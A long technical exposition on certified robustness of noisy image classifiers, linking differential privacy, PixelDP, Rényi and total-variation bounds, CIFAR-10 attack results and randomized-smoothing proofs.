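To see what differential privacy requires, suppose a hospital publishes a count of patients with some disease, plus random noise. The procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ S).

With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is 1.105, so changing one patient's record raises the probability of any published result by at most 10.5 per cent. Someone who reads the result therefore learns little about that patient.

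Taking logarithms turns the condition into D_∞(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ ε, where D_∞ is the maximum divergence, so the privacy literature's ε is an output tolerance in the sense used here. Requiring that inputs differ in one record also bounds a distance, the number of differing records, by 1. In their 2019 note, Pinot and colleagues recall a version called metric privacy, which allows any distance measure between inputs and any radius α.

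*Rényi differential privacy*, which Mironov proposed in 2017, replaces D_∞ with the Rényi divergence of order λ. The condition is

D_λ(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ ε for all x and x′ within distance α of each other.

This is weaker at any finite order, but it still limits the probability of each result. In their 2021 paper, Pinot and colleagues use the bound Q(S) ≤ (e^D × P(S))^((λ−1)/λ), where D is the order-λ divergence of Q from P. In the stop-sign example, order 2 limits the altered probability of "yield sign" to 0.33, while the actual value is 0.2. As λ grows, the exponent tends to 1 and the bound approaches the ordinary privacy inequality, which gives 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, equal to the actual value.

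Another way to relax the definition is to add a constant to the right-hand side:

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ S) + κ.

Privacy papers write δ for κ and call the condition (ε, δ)-differential privacy, but here δ already stands for the attacker's change. The outputs P and Q satisfy the inequality in both directions with ε = 0.693 and κ = 0, with ε = 0.5 and κ = 0.035, or with ε = 0 and κ = 0.1. At ε = 0, the smallest possible κ equals the total variation distance between P and Q.

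The pair (ε, δ) in this sense is easy to confuse with (ε, γ), but the constant κ loosens the bound on probabilities at every input, while γ exempts some inputs from the bound.

### When privacy and robustness are the same condition

With γ = 0, robustness requires that for almost every input x, and every x′ within distance α of it, the two output distributions differ by at most ε. If D is the Rényi divergence, this is nearly identical to the definition of Rényi privacy. Pinot and colleagues therefore claim that a classifier is robust in D_λ with radius α, tolerance ε and γ = 0 if and only if it is "almost surely" Rényi-private with the same λ, ε and α. They call the proof straightforward, since it consists of comparing the definitions. Strictly, both definitions must also put the two distributions in the same order, and in their note they do not.

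"Almost surely" means with probability 1 under the data distribution, whereas ordinary differential privacy must hold for every pair of neighboring inputs. If the data never have x₁ between −1 and 1, the half-space classifier sign(x₁) is robust at radius 0.5 with ε = 0 and γ = 0. But it is not private, because the points x₁ = −0.1 and x₁ = 0.1 are 0.2 apart and get different labels with certainty, so the divergence between their output distributions is infinite. A hospital could not accept a privacy guarantee that leaves out unusual databases, because those need protection too.

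Noise that has the same distribution at every input removes the difference, because its bound holds at every x.

Despite this mathematical equivalence, robustness and differential privacy usually protect different things. In machine learning, differential privacy usually protects the training set, so that nobody can tell from a model whether it learned from a particular person's data. Lecuyer and colleagues stress that their use is completely different, because they treat pixels as the records and protect the model's predictions. A robust model may therefore still leak its training data, and a privately trained model may still be easy to fool.

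Pinot and colleagues expect the link between robustness and differential privacy to be useful in three situations. Image and voice applications may need both properties, and designers could use the same tools to provide them. Designers who need only robustness can borrow noise distributions from the privacy literature. If they need only privacy, they could test it by adapting attacks on classifiers, an approach that Pinot and colleagues suggest in their note but do not try.

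### PixelDP step by step

PixelDP is a defence that Lecuyer and colleagues based on differential privacy. A noisy network gives each label k a random score A_k(x) between 0 and 1, and the classifier returns the label with the highest expected score, E[A_k(x)].

Lecuyer and colleagues first choose the noise so that the scores satisfy the privacy inequality with constants ε and κ for every change δ of size at most r. They only need to check this where the noise enters, because of the data-processing inequality.

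Next they convert a statement about probabilities into one about averages. The expected value of a score between 0 and 1 is the integral, over t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the score exceeds t. Applying the privacy inequality at each t gives

E[A_k(x)] ≤ e^ε × E[A_k(x + δ)] + κ.

The same inequality holds with x and x + δ exchanged. After an attack, the expected score of the leading label k is therefore at least (E[A_k(x)] − κ)/e^ε, and that of any other label i is at most e^ε × E[A_i(x)] + κ. The label cannot change if the first number is larger than the second, which rearranges to

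E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) × E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε) × κ for every other label i.

If the condition holds for the true expected scores, no change of size up to r can alter the label. The certificate is uncertain only when one estimates those scores from a finite sample, so the constant κ is not the probability that the certificate is wrong.

The last ingredient is a formula for the noise. The classical *Gaussian mechanism* of differential privacy guarantees the inequality, for ε at most 1, if

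σ = r × √(2 log(1.25/κ))/ε.

This formula applies to noise added to the image itself. For noise added deeper in the network, one multiplies the right-hand side by the sensitivity. With σ fixed, doubling r doubles ε.

In the running example, the label that the network returns gets a score of 1 and the other gets 0, so the expected scores are p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. For each ε, the condition for an unchanged label gives an upper bound on κ of (0.9 − 0.1e^(2ε))/(1 + e^ε). The Gaussian formula with σ = 0.5 then converts ε and this bound into a radius.

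| ε | Largest κ | Radius r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.237 | 0.137 |
| 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.187 |
| 0.94 | 0.069 | 0.195 |
| 1.00 | 0.043 | 0.193 |

A larger ε permits a larger change for the same noise but leaves less room for κ, and the best compromise is near ε = 0.94. Cohen and colleagues combine the steps into one formula for the radius,

r = max over ε of σε/√(2 log(1.25(1 + e^ε)/(p_A − e^(2ε) p_B))),

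which gives the same result. PixelDP thus certifies that no change of ℓ2 norm below about 0.195 can turn the stop sign into a yield sign.

Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, satisfies the privacy inequality with κ = 0 and without a cap on ε. With Laplace noise of the same σ and the same label probabilities, PixelDP would certify a radius of 0.39, but in the ℓ1 norm.

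### Where the slack enters

The largest ℓ2 radius provable from these numbers is 0.64, more than three times the PixelDP figure. Two steps cause this gap.

One is the Gaussian formula, which is safe but crude. Take two Gaussian clouds whose centres are a distance r apart. The event that violates the privacy inequality most is the set of points where one density is more than e^ε times the other, so the smallest κ that works is

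κ = Φ(r/(2σ) − εσ/r) − e^ε × Φ(−r/(2σ) − εσ/r).

At r = 0.195 and ε = 0.94 this is 0.0016, while the classical formula assumes 0.069, about forty times as much.

PixelDP also bounds each label's score separately. At the certified radius, its bounds allow "stop sign" to fall to 0.325 while "yield sign" rises to 0.325. With only two labels, this is impossible because the scores add up to 1, so it would be enough to show that "yield sign" stays below 0.5.

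The next table gives the best radius in the running example with each step as PixelDP has it and with the step repaired.

| | Classical Gaussian formula | Smallest κ that works |
|---|---|---|
| Each label bounded separately | 0.195 | 0.52 |
| Scores known to add up to 1 | 0.27 | 0.64 |

With both repairs, the privacy argument gives the optimal radius at ε = 0.82, so the looseness in this two-label case comes from particular inequalities, not from differential privacy itself. Cohen and colleagues derived the same radius from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about the best way to tell two distributions apart. They dropped the name PixelDP because their proof no longer involves privacy. The two approaches are still closely related, because f-differential privacy, a newer form of privacy, uses the same lemma to find the best possible bound on how far each probability can move, as Pinot and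 colleagues note in their 2021 paper.

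## How added noise makes a classifier robust, and what accuracy survives an attack

Adding Gaussian noise to an image limits how far any small change can move the randomised classifier's output. In total variation distance, the output tolerance is

ε = 2Φ(α/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ is again the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The formula depends only on the ratio of the attacker's radius α to the noise level σ. When both are 0.5, ε is 0.38, and since the error rate can't rise by more than ε, the same number limits how much accuracy an attack can destroy.

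### Gaussian noise on the image

The data-processing inequality means we only need to compare the noisy images. If the attacker's change δ has ℓ2 norm r, the noisy copies of x and x + δ follow two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, with centres a distance r apart.

The two clouds differ most in probability on the set of points nearer to x than to x + δ, where the first cloud is denser. The boundary of this set is flat and lies halfway between the centres, r/2 from each. Only the noise along δ affects which side a noisy copy falls on, and that component is normal with standard deviation σ. A noisy copy of x therefore falls on x's side with probability Φ(r/(2σ)), and a noisy copy of x + δ falls there with probability 1 − Φ(r/(2σ)). The total variation distance is the difference between these probabilities, 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1. It grows with r, so the worst case is r = α.

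For the Rényi divergence of order λ, one can again ignore every direction except that of δ. Let p be the normal density with mean 0 and q the one with mean r, both with standard deviation σ. Multiplying out the squares in the exponents gives

p(z)^λ × q(z)^(1−λ) = e^(λ(λ−1)r²/(2σ²)) × n(z),

where n is another normal density, with mean (1 − λ)r. Since n integrates to 1, only the first factor remains. Taking its logarithm and dividing by λ − 1 gives λr²/(2σ²), so the tolerance is

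ε = λα²/(2σ²).

Pinot and colleagues' 2021 paper reaches this result in its proof, but the theorem as printed has σ where it should have σ², and the introduction also leaves out λ. A change of units shows the printed version can't be right. Moving from a brightness scale of 0 to 1 to one of 0 to 255 multiplies both α and σ by 255, which doesn't affect the classifier. The ratio α²/σ² stays the same, but α²/σ becomes 255 times larger. When σ is below 1, the misprint makes the guarantee look too strong. At α = σ = 0.5 and order 1, the printed formula gives 0.25 instead of 0.5.

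Neither formula depends on the image x or the network f, so the exception share γ is 0 for any base network. No formula that uses only α and σ can give a tighter bound than the total variation formula. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the half-space classifier's output moved by up to 2Φ(0.1) − 1 ≈ 0.08, which equals that bound.

### Other noise, and noise inside the network

The 2019 paper by Pinot and colleagues covers many kinds of noise and lets the noise enter at any layer. Let g be the part of the network before the noise. Its *sensitivity* at radius α is

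Δ = the largest value of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ over all x and x′ within distance α of each other.

Sensitivity here is a distance that already takes the radius into account, which differs slightly from PixelDP, where it is a ratio. The attacker's change can be measured in one norm and the values that receive the noise in another.

For Gaussian noise at a hidden layer, Δ replaces α in both formulas. If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, σ² is its variance in the weakest direction, because the attacker may be able to shift the layer's activations in that direction.

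The general theorem concerns noise from an *exponential family*, a class of distributions whose densities have the form

exp(⟨θ, t(z)⟩ + k(z) − u(θ)).

Here t and k are fixed functions, θ is a list of parameters, ⟨θ, t(z)⟩ is the sum of their products term by term, and u(θ) makes the total probability 1. Suppose that shifting z by a distance s never changes t by more than ω_t(s) or k by more than ω_k(s). The noisy network is then robust in the Rényi divergence of every order, with γ = 0 and

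ε = ‖θ‖₂ × ω_t(Δ) + ω_k(Δ).

The proof compares the two densities at a single noisy value. The term u(θ) cancels in the logarithm of their ratio, leaving θ times the change in t, plus the change in k. The theorem's assumption limits both, which bounds the maximum divergence. The same bound holds for divergences of every lower order, since they are at most as large.

Laplace noise is the simplest example. Its density is proportional to e^(−‖z‖₁/b), so t(z) = ‖z‖₁, θ = −1/b and k = 0. A shift of ℓ1 norm at most Δ changes ‖z‖₁ by at most Δ, so ε = Δ/b. Since b = σ/√2, Laplace noise with σ = 0.5 on the image gives ε ≈ 1.41 against an attack of ℓ1 radius 0.5.

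Gaussian noise belongs to the exponential family but violates the assumption. Its t contains z², and a shift of s changes z² by 2zs + s², which has no upper limit as z grows. Gaussian noise therefore needs the separate proof above, and its tolerance grows without limit as λ does. Noise from the ordinary exponential distribution also violates the assumption. This noise is never negative, so a shift can make a noisy value possible for one image and impossible for the other, which makes the Rényi divergence infinite. Pinot and colleagues nevertheless included exponential noise in their experiments.

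The network tolerated more noise when it was added after the first layer instead of to the image. It classified 88.6 per cent of unaltered test images correctly with Gaussian noise of σ = 2 after the first layer, against 82.4 per cent with σ = 0.5 on the image. The larger noise does not necessarily give a stronger guarantee, because the two guarantees are identical if the first layer can magnify distances fourfold.

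The advice to add noise early has some experimental support. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) found that noise in one of the first three layers consistently worked better than noise in later ones. However, the paper measured accuracy under particular attacks, and other explanations are possible.

### From output movement to errors

Let y be the true label of x. "The answer is not y" is an event, and its probability is the classifier's error rate on x. A change of size at most α moves the probability of any event by at most ε in total variation, so even the worst change raises the error rate on x by at most ε. Averaging over all images gives

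error under attack ≤ ordinary error + ε.

The bound applies only if the attacker chooses the change to the input before the classifier draws its noise. If the attacker knew the noise in advance, the classifier would be an ordinary network that gives each input a fixed label, and the bound would not apply.

Pinot and colleagues also prove two bounds from a Rényi tolerance. Write R for the ordinary error and R_α for the error under attack. The *multiplicative* bound is

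R_α ≤ (e^ε × R)^((λ−1)/λ).

For a single image, this is the Rényi privacy inequality from the previous section, applied to the event of a wrong answer. It still holds when averaged over images because raising a number to a power between 0 and 1 is concave, so the average of the powers is at most the power of the average.

The multiplicative bound is useful for very accurate models because it shrinks to zero as R does, while the total variation bound never falls below ε. For example, if α = σ and the ordinary error R is 1 per cent, the multiplicative bound limits the error under attack to 12.6 per cent at the best order, near λ = 3. The total variation bound limits it to 39 per cent.

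The *additive entropy* bound is

R_α − R ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × E[e^(−H(M(x)))],

where H is the Shannon entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i, which measures how spread out the answers are. It is 0 if the classifier always gives the same label and log K if it chooses among K labels at random.

The bound is above 0 even at ε = 0, when an attack can't change the output at all. In the running example, H is 0.325 and e^(−H) is 0.72, so the bound still allows the error to rise by 28 percentage points. For a classifier that guesses among ten labels at random, it allows a rise of 90 points.

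The slack comes from the proof, which replaces the rise in error with the probability that an answer on the altered image differs from an independent answer on the original. In the running example, two independent answers differ with probability 0.18 even without an attack, and a further inequality raises this to 0.28. The supplement to the 2019 paper has a total variation version with a similar flaw. It allows the error to rise by ε plus the probability that two independent answers on the same image differ. The 2021 proof removes the extra term by comparing probabilities directly.

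For Gaussian noise, the Neyman-Pearson lemma leads to a sharper bound,

R_α ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(R) + α/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Pinot and colleagues outline this approach in a remark in the 2021 paper. They ask for a convex function, but the averaging step needs a concave one, which this is. For the model with 1 per cent error it gives 9.2 per cent, the lowest of these limits.

### A guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10

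CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. With σ = 0.5, the network in the 2019 paper classifies 82.4 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. Pixel values here run from −1 to 1, so this σ and an attack limit of 0.5 in ℓ2 norm would both be 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1 used earlier. An attacker with that limit could change a single colour value in one pixel by about 64 of the usual 255 brightness levels if it left the rest of the image unchanged.

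| Bound | Error under attack, at most | Accuracy under attack, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.559 | 0.441 |
| Multiplicative Rényi, best order | 0.689 | 0.311 |
| Additive entropy, if the entropy were 0 | 0.569 | 0.431 |
| Neyman-Pearson | 0.528 | 0.472 |

For this radius, Pinot and colleagues (2021) report a guaranteed accuracy of 0.45 and a clean accuracy of "over 0.82". The total variation bound limits the loss of accuracy to 0.38, which guarantees only 0.44. A clean accuracy of 0.833 would explain the difference, but so might a misprint in their entropy bound, which has σ in place of σ². Their curves use the better of the two bounds at each radius. The correct entropy bound on the loss is at least 0.39 here, so it can't improve on total variation, but the misprinted one could be as low as 0.22. The claim of 0.45 is still safe for a model with 82.4 per cent clean accuracy,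 because the Neyman-Pearson bound guarantees 0.47.

The uncertainty in the clean accuracy carries over to these floors. With 10,000 test images and one noise draw for each, sampling error alone is a little under one percentage point either way.

More noise lowers ε but also makes the images harder to classify. The next table shows the clean accuracies from the 2019 paper minus the total variation tolerance.

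| σ | Clean accuracy | Floor at α = 0.1 | Floor at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.954 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.913 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 0.32 | 0.876 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.824 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

At the smaller radius, the gain from raising σ from 0.32 to 0.5 no longer makes up for the lost accuracy. Pinot and colleagues consider the guarantees insufficient for radii above 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.3 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

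All these floors are calculated from accuracy on images the network did not see in training. Pinot and colleagues also tried to bound that accuracy using the training error. Their bound on the gap between training and test error is roughly √(NK/n) + ε, where n is the number of training images, K is the number of labels and N is the number of balls of radius α needed to cover the training images. With ten labels, the square root is below 1 only if each ball covers more than ten images on average, which is unlikely for photographs and small α. They left open the corresponding question for smoothed classifiers. Jin, Yi and Huang later proved a bound for a classifier that adds noise to the network's weights as well as its input, in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025). Their bound holds under attack within a certified radius.

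### The 2019 experiments

Pinot and colleagues also attacked their networks. They used a Wide ResNet, a common type of image classifier, with 28 layers, and added noise to the images both in training and in use. There were three attacks:

- ElasticNet looks for a change that fools the network and has a small ℓ1 norm.
- The Carlini and Wagner attack does the same with the ℓ2 norm.
- Projected gradient descent searches within a fixed ℓ∞ radius, here 0.06.

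At each step, the attacks averaged over 80 noise samples, using the Expectation over Transformation technique. The table shows the share of test images classified correctly after 60 steps of the first two attacks and 20 of the third.

| Noise | No attack | ElasticNet | Carlini and Wagner | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.958 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.384 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.01 | 0.954 | 0.193 | 0.294 | 0.408 |
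| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.824 | 0.448 | 0.523 | 0.587 |
| Laplace, σ = 0.5 | 0.846 | 0.464 | 0.494 | 0.589 |

They then compared noise with adversarial training, which trains a network on images that an attack has altered. The Carlini and Wagner attack ran for 30 steps in this test.

| Defence | No attack | Carlini and Wagner | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.873 | 0.468 | 0.456 |
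| Gaussian, σ = 0.32 | 0.876 | 0.512 | 0.566 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.824 | 0.489 | 0.587 |

On these figures, noise with σ = 0.32 matches adversarial training on clean images and beats it under both attacks. On ImageNet, noise did better under one attack and worse under the other. A network with σ = 0.1 kept 30.1 per cent accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack, compared with 10.0 per cent for an adversarially trained network. Under projected gradient descent it kept 6.1 per cent, compared with 23.9 per cent.

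Pinot and colleagues warn that attacks averaging over many more than 80 noise samples would weaken these results. They correctly add that accuracy can never fall below their theoretical bounds, but for projected gradient descent the bounds guarantee no accuracy. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 0.06 gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.06 × √3072 = 3.3. With σ = 0.5, the total variation tolerance is then 0.999, so the true accuracy against the best attack of that size could be anywhere from 0 to 0.587.

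With σ = 0.01, accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack rises from 0.034 to 0.294, although so little noise guarantees almost nothing even at α = 0.05, where ε is 0.99. The gain may overstate the defence's robustness. The attack searches for the smallest change that alters the classification, which tends to leave the image just across the decision boundary, where slight noise may move it back. If so, a somewhat larger change would defeat the defence.

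### What later tests did to such comparisons

Better attacks have repeatedly lowered the measured accuracy of randomised defences. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) describes a defence that trained networks on noisy images with a modified activation function and later proved weak against projected gradient descent and the Carlini and Wagner attack. Attackers weakened another defence, which resized and padded images at random, by applying the same random transformations while building their attacks.

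*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide that Pinot and colleagues tried to follow when testing their defence, recommends averaging over the randomness and also attacking the model with the randomness fixed. If the attack fails even then, it is probably faulty. In the first row of the 2019 results, projected gradient descent left a network with no defence at 38 per cent accuracy, so by a similar standard it was probably too weak to measure the defended networks well. The results had not levelled off either, since accuracy with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 fell from 0.694 after ten steps to 0.587 after twenty.

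In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether defences that add random noise work because of the randomness. They made three such defences reuse the same noise for every prediction. One of them, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to clean up noisy images. DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 88 per cent with fresh noise, 67 per cent with one fixed noise pattern and 83 per cent when it alternated between two. With three patterns, it did as well as with fresh noise. For majority voting over noisy copies, fixed and fresh noise gave the same accuracy under attack when the vote used about five or more copies.

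Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from other parts of these defences, such as the cleaning step or the voting. Their evidence is weaker for the randomised classifier of Pinot and colleagues, which uses a single noisy copy and has no cleaning step. The theorem for that classifier does require fresh noise, but Lucas and colleagues' experiments are a good reason not to attribute every gain in a table of attacks to randomness.

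They also describe an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. If the classifier is right with probability p each time, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. In the running example, a change of size 0.5 can lower the probability of "stop sign" from 0.9 to 0.61. The chance of five correct answers in a row is then below 9 per cent. The bounds on error under attack cover only a single answer.

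Recent work is more careful with accuracy figures measured under attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tests a randomised defence on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of attack, including a version of the standard AutoAttack suite made for random models. The paper does not treat the AutoAttack result as a worst-case figure, and accuracy under projected gradient descent kept falling as the attack took more steps. The 2019 comparison with adversarial training shows that noise did better against those attacks at that strength, but it does not establish which defence is more robust.

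### When the most likely label is safe

The total variation bound can also protect a fixed label. If no label's probability can move by more than ε, the most likely one stays ahead as long as its lead over the runner-up is more than 2ε. Pinot and colleagues call this *mode preservation*. Setting the lead p_A − p_B equal to 2ε and solving for the radius gives

α = 2σ × Φ⁻¹(1/2 + (p_A − p_B)/4).

In the running example the lead is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so ε may be as large as 0.4. With σ = 0.5 the radius is Φ⁻¹(0.7) = 0.52, and no smaller change can make "yield sign" the more likely answer. Repairing PixelDP's Gaussian formula while still bounding each label separately gave the same radius, because the privacy inequality with its ε set to 0 is a total variation bound.

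The bound does not cover some images that the randomised classifier usually gets right. At α = σ, the required lead is 0.77, so with two labels the bound does not cover an image that the classifier gets right 88 per cent of the time. Pinot and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they infer that an attacker can change the majority label only on images where the classifier is already inaccurate.

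The radius of 0.52 is still smaller than the 0.64 that can be proved from the same numbers. The total variation bound allows for an attack that lowers any label's probability by 0.4, but only a label that starts at 0.7 can lose that much. At this radius, a label that starts at 0.9 can fall no lower than 0.59, so it stays well ahead of the other labels.

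## Turning noisy outputs into one fixed prediction

The randomised classifier can give different answers for the same image from one noise draw to the next, and its guarantee does not depend on how reliably the network classifies that image. With σ = 0.5 and an attack of size 0.5, the output tolerance is 0.38 whether the network labels 99 per cent or 51 per cent of the image's noisy copies correctly.

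The smoothed classifier's vote over the noisy copies solves both problems. The answer is fixed, and each image gets its own certified radius, which is larger when the vote is more decisive. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change of ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the smoothed classifier's label. In the running example Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.2816 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.2816, so R = 0.25 × 2.563 = 0.641. With two labels and the same noise, the radius would be 0.13 if p_A were 0.6 and 1.16 if it were 0.99.

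The smoothed classifier gives each image a fixed label, so its guarantee must again allow a share γ of images to be exceptions. The share of images whose certified radius is α or less is an upper bound on γ at radius α. If 300 of 1,000 test images have a certified radius of 0.5 or less, the smoothed classifier is (0.5, 0.3)-robust on that test set in the fixed-label sense.

### The worst network is a half-space

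The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier f beyond p_A and p_B, so its proof has to cover the most fragile network with those probabilities. Let δ be a change of ℓ2 norm r, let X be a noisy copy of x, let Y be a noisy copy of x + δ, and let S be the region where f outputs A. X falls in S with probability p_A, and we want the lowest possible probability that Y falls in S.

At any point z, the density of Y divided by the density of X is

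exp((2⟨δ, z − x⟩ − r²)/(2σ²)).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it rises in that direction. The classifier that makes A least likely after the attack therefore outputs A where the ratio is lowest. That region is a half-space H, the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The noise along δ is normal with standard deviation σ, so X falls in H with probability p_A if the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.

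By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, any region S with at least as much probability under X as H also has at least as much under Y. Let t be the value of the ratio on the boundary of H. Since S has at least as much probability under X as H does, the part of S outside H has at least as much probability under X as the part of H outside S. The ratio is above t outside H, so that part of S has at least t times as much probability under Y as under X. The ratio is at most t inside H, so the part of H outside S has at most t times as much probability under Y as under X. S therefore has at least as much probability under Y as H does.

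The attack moves the centre of the noise a distance r towards the boundary. Y therefore falls in H with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and the probability of A after the attack is at least this large. The same argument in reverse, with a half-space on the far side of x, limits the probability of B to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The label stays A while the lower limit for A is above the upper limit for B, which means

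Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ.

Solving for r gives r < R. The other labels are no more likely than B to begin with, so they can't overtake A within this distance either.

In the running example, the probability of "stop sign" is at least 0.78 after a change of size 0.25 and at least 0.61 after a change of size 0.5. The lower limit falls to 0.5 at a change of size 0.641, where "yield sign" could become equally likely.

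With more than two labels, the radius also depends on the runner-up's probability, p_B. If p_A is 0.6 and several other labels share the rest, none with more than 0.1, the radius is 0.38. Replacing p_B with 1 − p_A = 0.4 reduces it to 0.13. Cohen and colleagues still make this replacement in practice, because they then need to estimate only one probability. The theorem remains valid if p_A is replaced by a lower bound and p_B by an upper bound, so it can be used with estimates.

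### What "tight" means here

Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius one can certify from σ, p_A and p_B alone. For every change δ longer than R, they construct a base classifier that has the same probabilities at x but whose smoothed version does not return A at x + δ. This base classifier returns A in the near half-space, B in the far one and other labels in between. The changes that one can certify from this information therefore form exactly the ℓ2 ball of radius R.

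If the network's decision region is a half-space, R equals the distance to the boundary. Suppose the base classifier is sign(x₁) and the image has x₁ = 0.641. With σ = 0.5, x₁ stays positive under the noise with probability Φ(0.641/0.5) = 0.9, so the theorem certifies a radius of R = 0.641. Decreasing x₁ by slightly more than this changes the label.

For other networks the theorem can underestimate the true radius. Suppose a network returns A only when x₁ is between −0.82 and 0.82, and the image has x₁ = 0. Then p_A is again 0.9 and R is again 0.641, but the smoothed label doesn't change until x₁ reaches about 0.82.

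The gradient of p_A distinguishes these two cases. In the half-space, p_A falls at a rate of 0.35 per unit of distance towards the boundary, while in the middle of the slab its gradient is zero. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) derives the largest radius provable from p_A and the length of its gradient. With this added constraint, the worst network is a slab between two parallel boundaries. If the gradient is zero in the running example, the certified radius rises from 0.64 to 0.82.

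Levine and colleagues regard this as a negative result, because even the largest possible gain is modest. The gradient can be zero when the network's wrong answers are split between two opposite sides of the image rather than spread evenly around it, which leaves half of them on the side the attacker chooses. Estimating the gradient also takes a lot of computation, since the number of noisy copies their method needs grows in proportion to the number of values in the image. They designed a variant that takes less computation and avoids this growth, but describe its gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as marginal.

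In the same year, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues were more optimistic in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* about what extra knowledge could achieve in principle. Gaussian noise makes p_A such a smooth function of the image that its derivatives at one point determine its value everywhere, so anyone who knew them all could calculate exactly which changes keep p_A above one half. This ideal certificate remains theoretical because nobody can measure all the derivatives of a large network from a realistic number of samples. Using only first derivatives, they improved the guarantees most for ℓ1 attacks and for ℓ2 attacks confined to one colour channel, and less for general ℓ2 attacks.

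### The same radius from a privacy curve

PixelDP describes the noise with a single pair of privacy constants. *f-differential privacy* uses a whole curve instead and recovers the full 0.641.

Imagine an observer who sees one output of a randomised procedure and has to guess whether the input was x or x + δ. The observer can raise a false alarm, by guessing x + δ when the input was x, or miss the change, by guessing x when it was x + δ. For each false-alarm rate a, the curve f(a) is a lower limit on the miss rate. A procedure is f-differentially private if no observer can beat this limit for any pair of inputs within the stated distance. If the two outputs have the same distribution, the observer can do no better than chance and f(a) = 1 − a. For Gaussian noise and a change of size r, the curve is

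G(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − r/σ).

The curve gives a robustness guarantee if the observer uses the network's answer to guess, saying "changed" whenever the answer is not A. On the original image, this raises a false alarm with probability 1 − p_A = 0.1. On the attacked image, the observer misses the change whenever the answer is still A, so the probability of A after an attack of size 0.5 is at least G(0.1) = Φ(1.28 − 1) = 0.61, as in the half-space proof.

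*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) extended this into a general rule. The smoothed label can't change if f(1 − p_A) > 1 − f(p_B), and with the Gaussian curve this condition gives R again.

A pair (ε, κ) from ordinary differential privacy corresponds to the straight line 1 − κ − e^ε × a, which bounds the curve from below. The best line touches the curve at a = 0.1. For a change of size 0.641, its slope is −2.27, or −e^0.82, which is why the repaired PixelDP argument reached the optimal radius at ε = 0.82. Using the curve itself accounts for all such lines, so one doesn't have to search for the right pair.

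The main benefit of returning to privacy is a rule for combining several noisy steps. Suppose a system looks at the image twice, with separate Gaussian noise of levels σ₁ and σ₂. The two looks together are as private as a single look whose noise level σ satisfies

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

Two looks at σ = 0.71 are therefore equivalent to one at σ = 0.5. The rule still holds if the system uses the result of the first look to decide what to do in the second. Lyu and colleagues use the first look to predict which pixels matter, then mask the others before the second. This helps against ℓ∞ attacks, which can alter every pixel a little, because changes to masked pixels no longer have any effect, so the second look needs less noise. It doesn't help against ℓ2 attacks, because the attacker can concentrate the whole change on the unmasked pixels.

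Lyu and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. One task was to decide whether the mouth was slightly open in photographs of faces, which they chose because the mouth fills only a small part of the picture. With σ = 0.5, masking raised certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004 from 45.0 to 79.3 per cent. On ImageNet photographs, with the same σ, masking raised certified accuracy at radius 0.001 only from 48.9 to 50.5 per cent.

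### How the shape of the noise decides the norm

Gaussian noise gives a guarantee within an ℓ2 ball because its density depends only on straight-line distance from the centre. Noise with a different shape can suit a different norm. For example, Laplace and uniform noise both give ℓ1 guarantees, and with two labels each proof takes only a few lines.

Under Laplace noise with scale b = σ/√2, a change of ℓ1 norm r can multiply the probability of a wrong label by at most e^(r/b). The vote is safe as long as (1 − p_A) × e^(r/b) is below one half, which gives

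R = b × log(1/(2(1 − p_A))).

Uniform noise draws each number independently from the interval between −λ and λ, so the noisy copies fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. A change δ shifts the cube, and the part that no longer overlaps the original is at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) of its volume. The probability of A can't fall by more than this fraction, and it stays above one half for every change of ℓ1 norm below

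R = 2λ × (p_A − 1/2).

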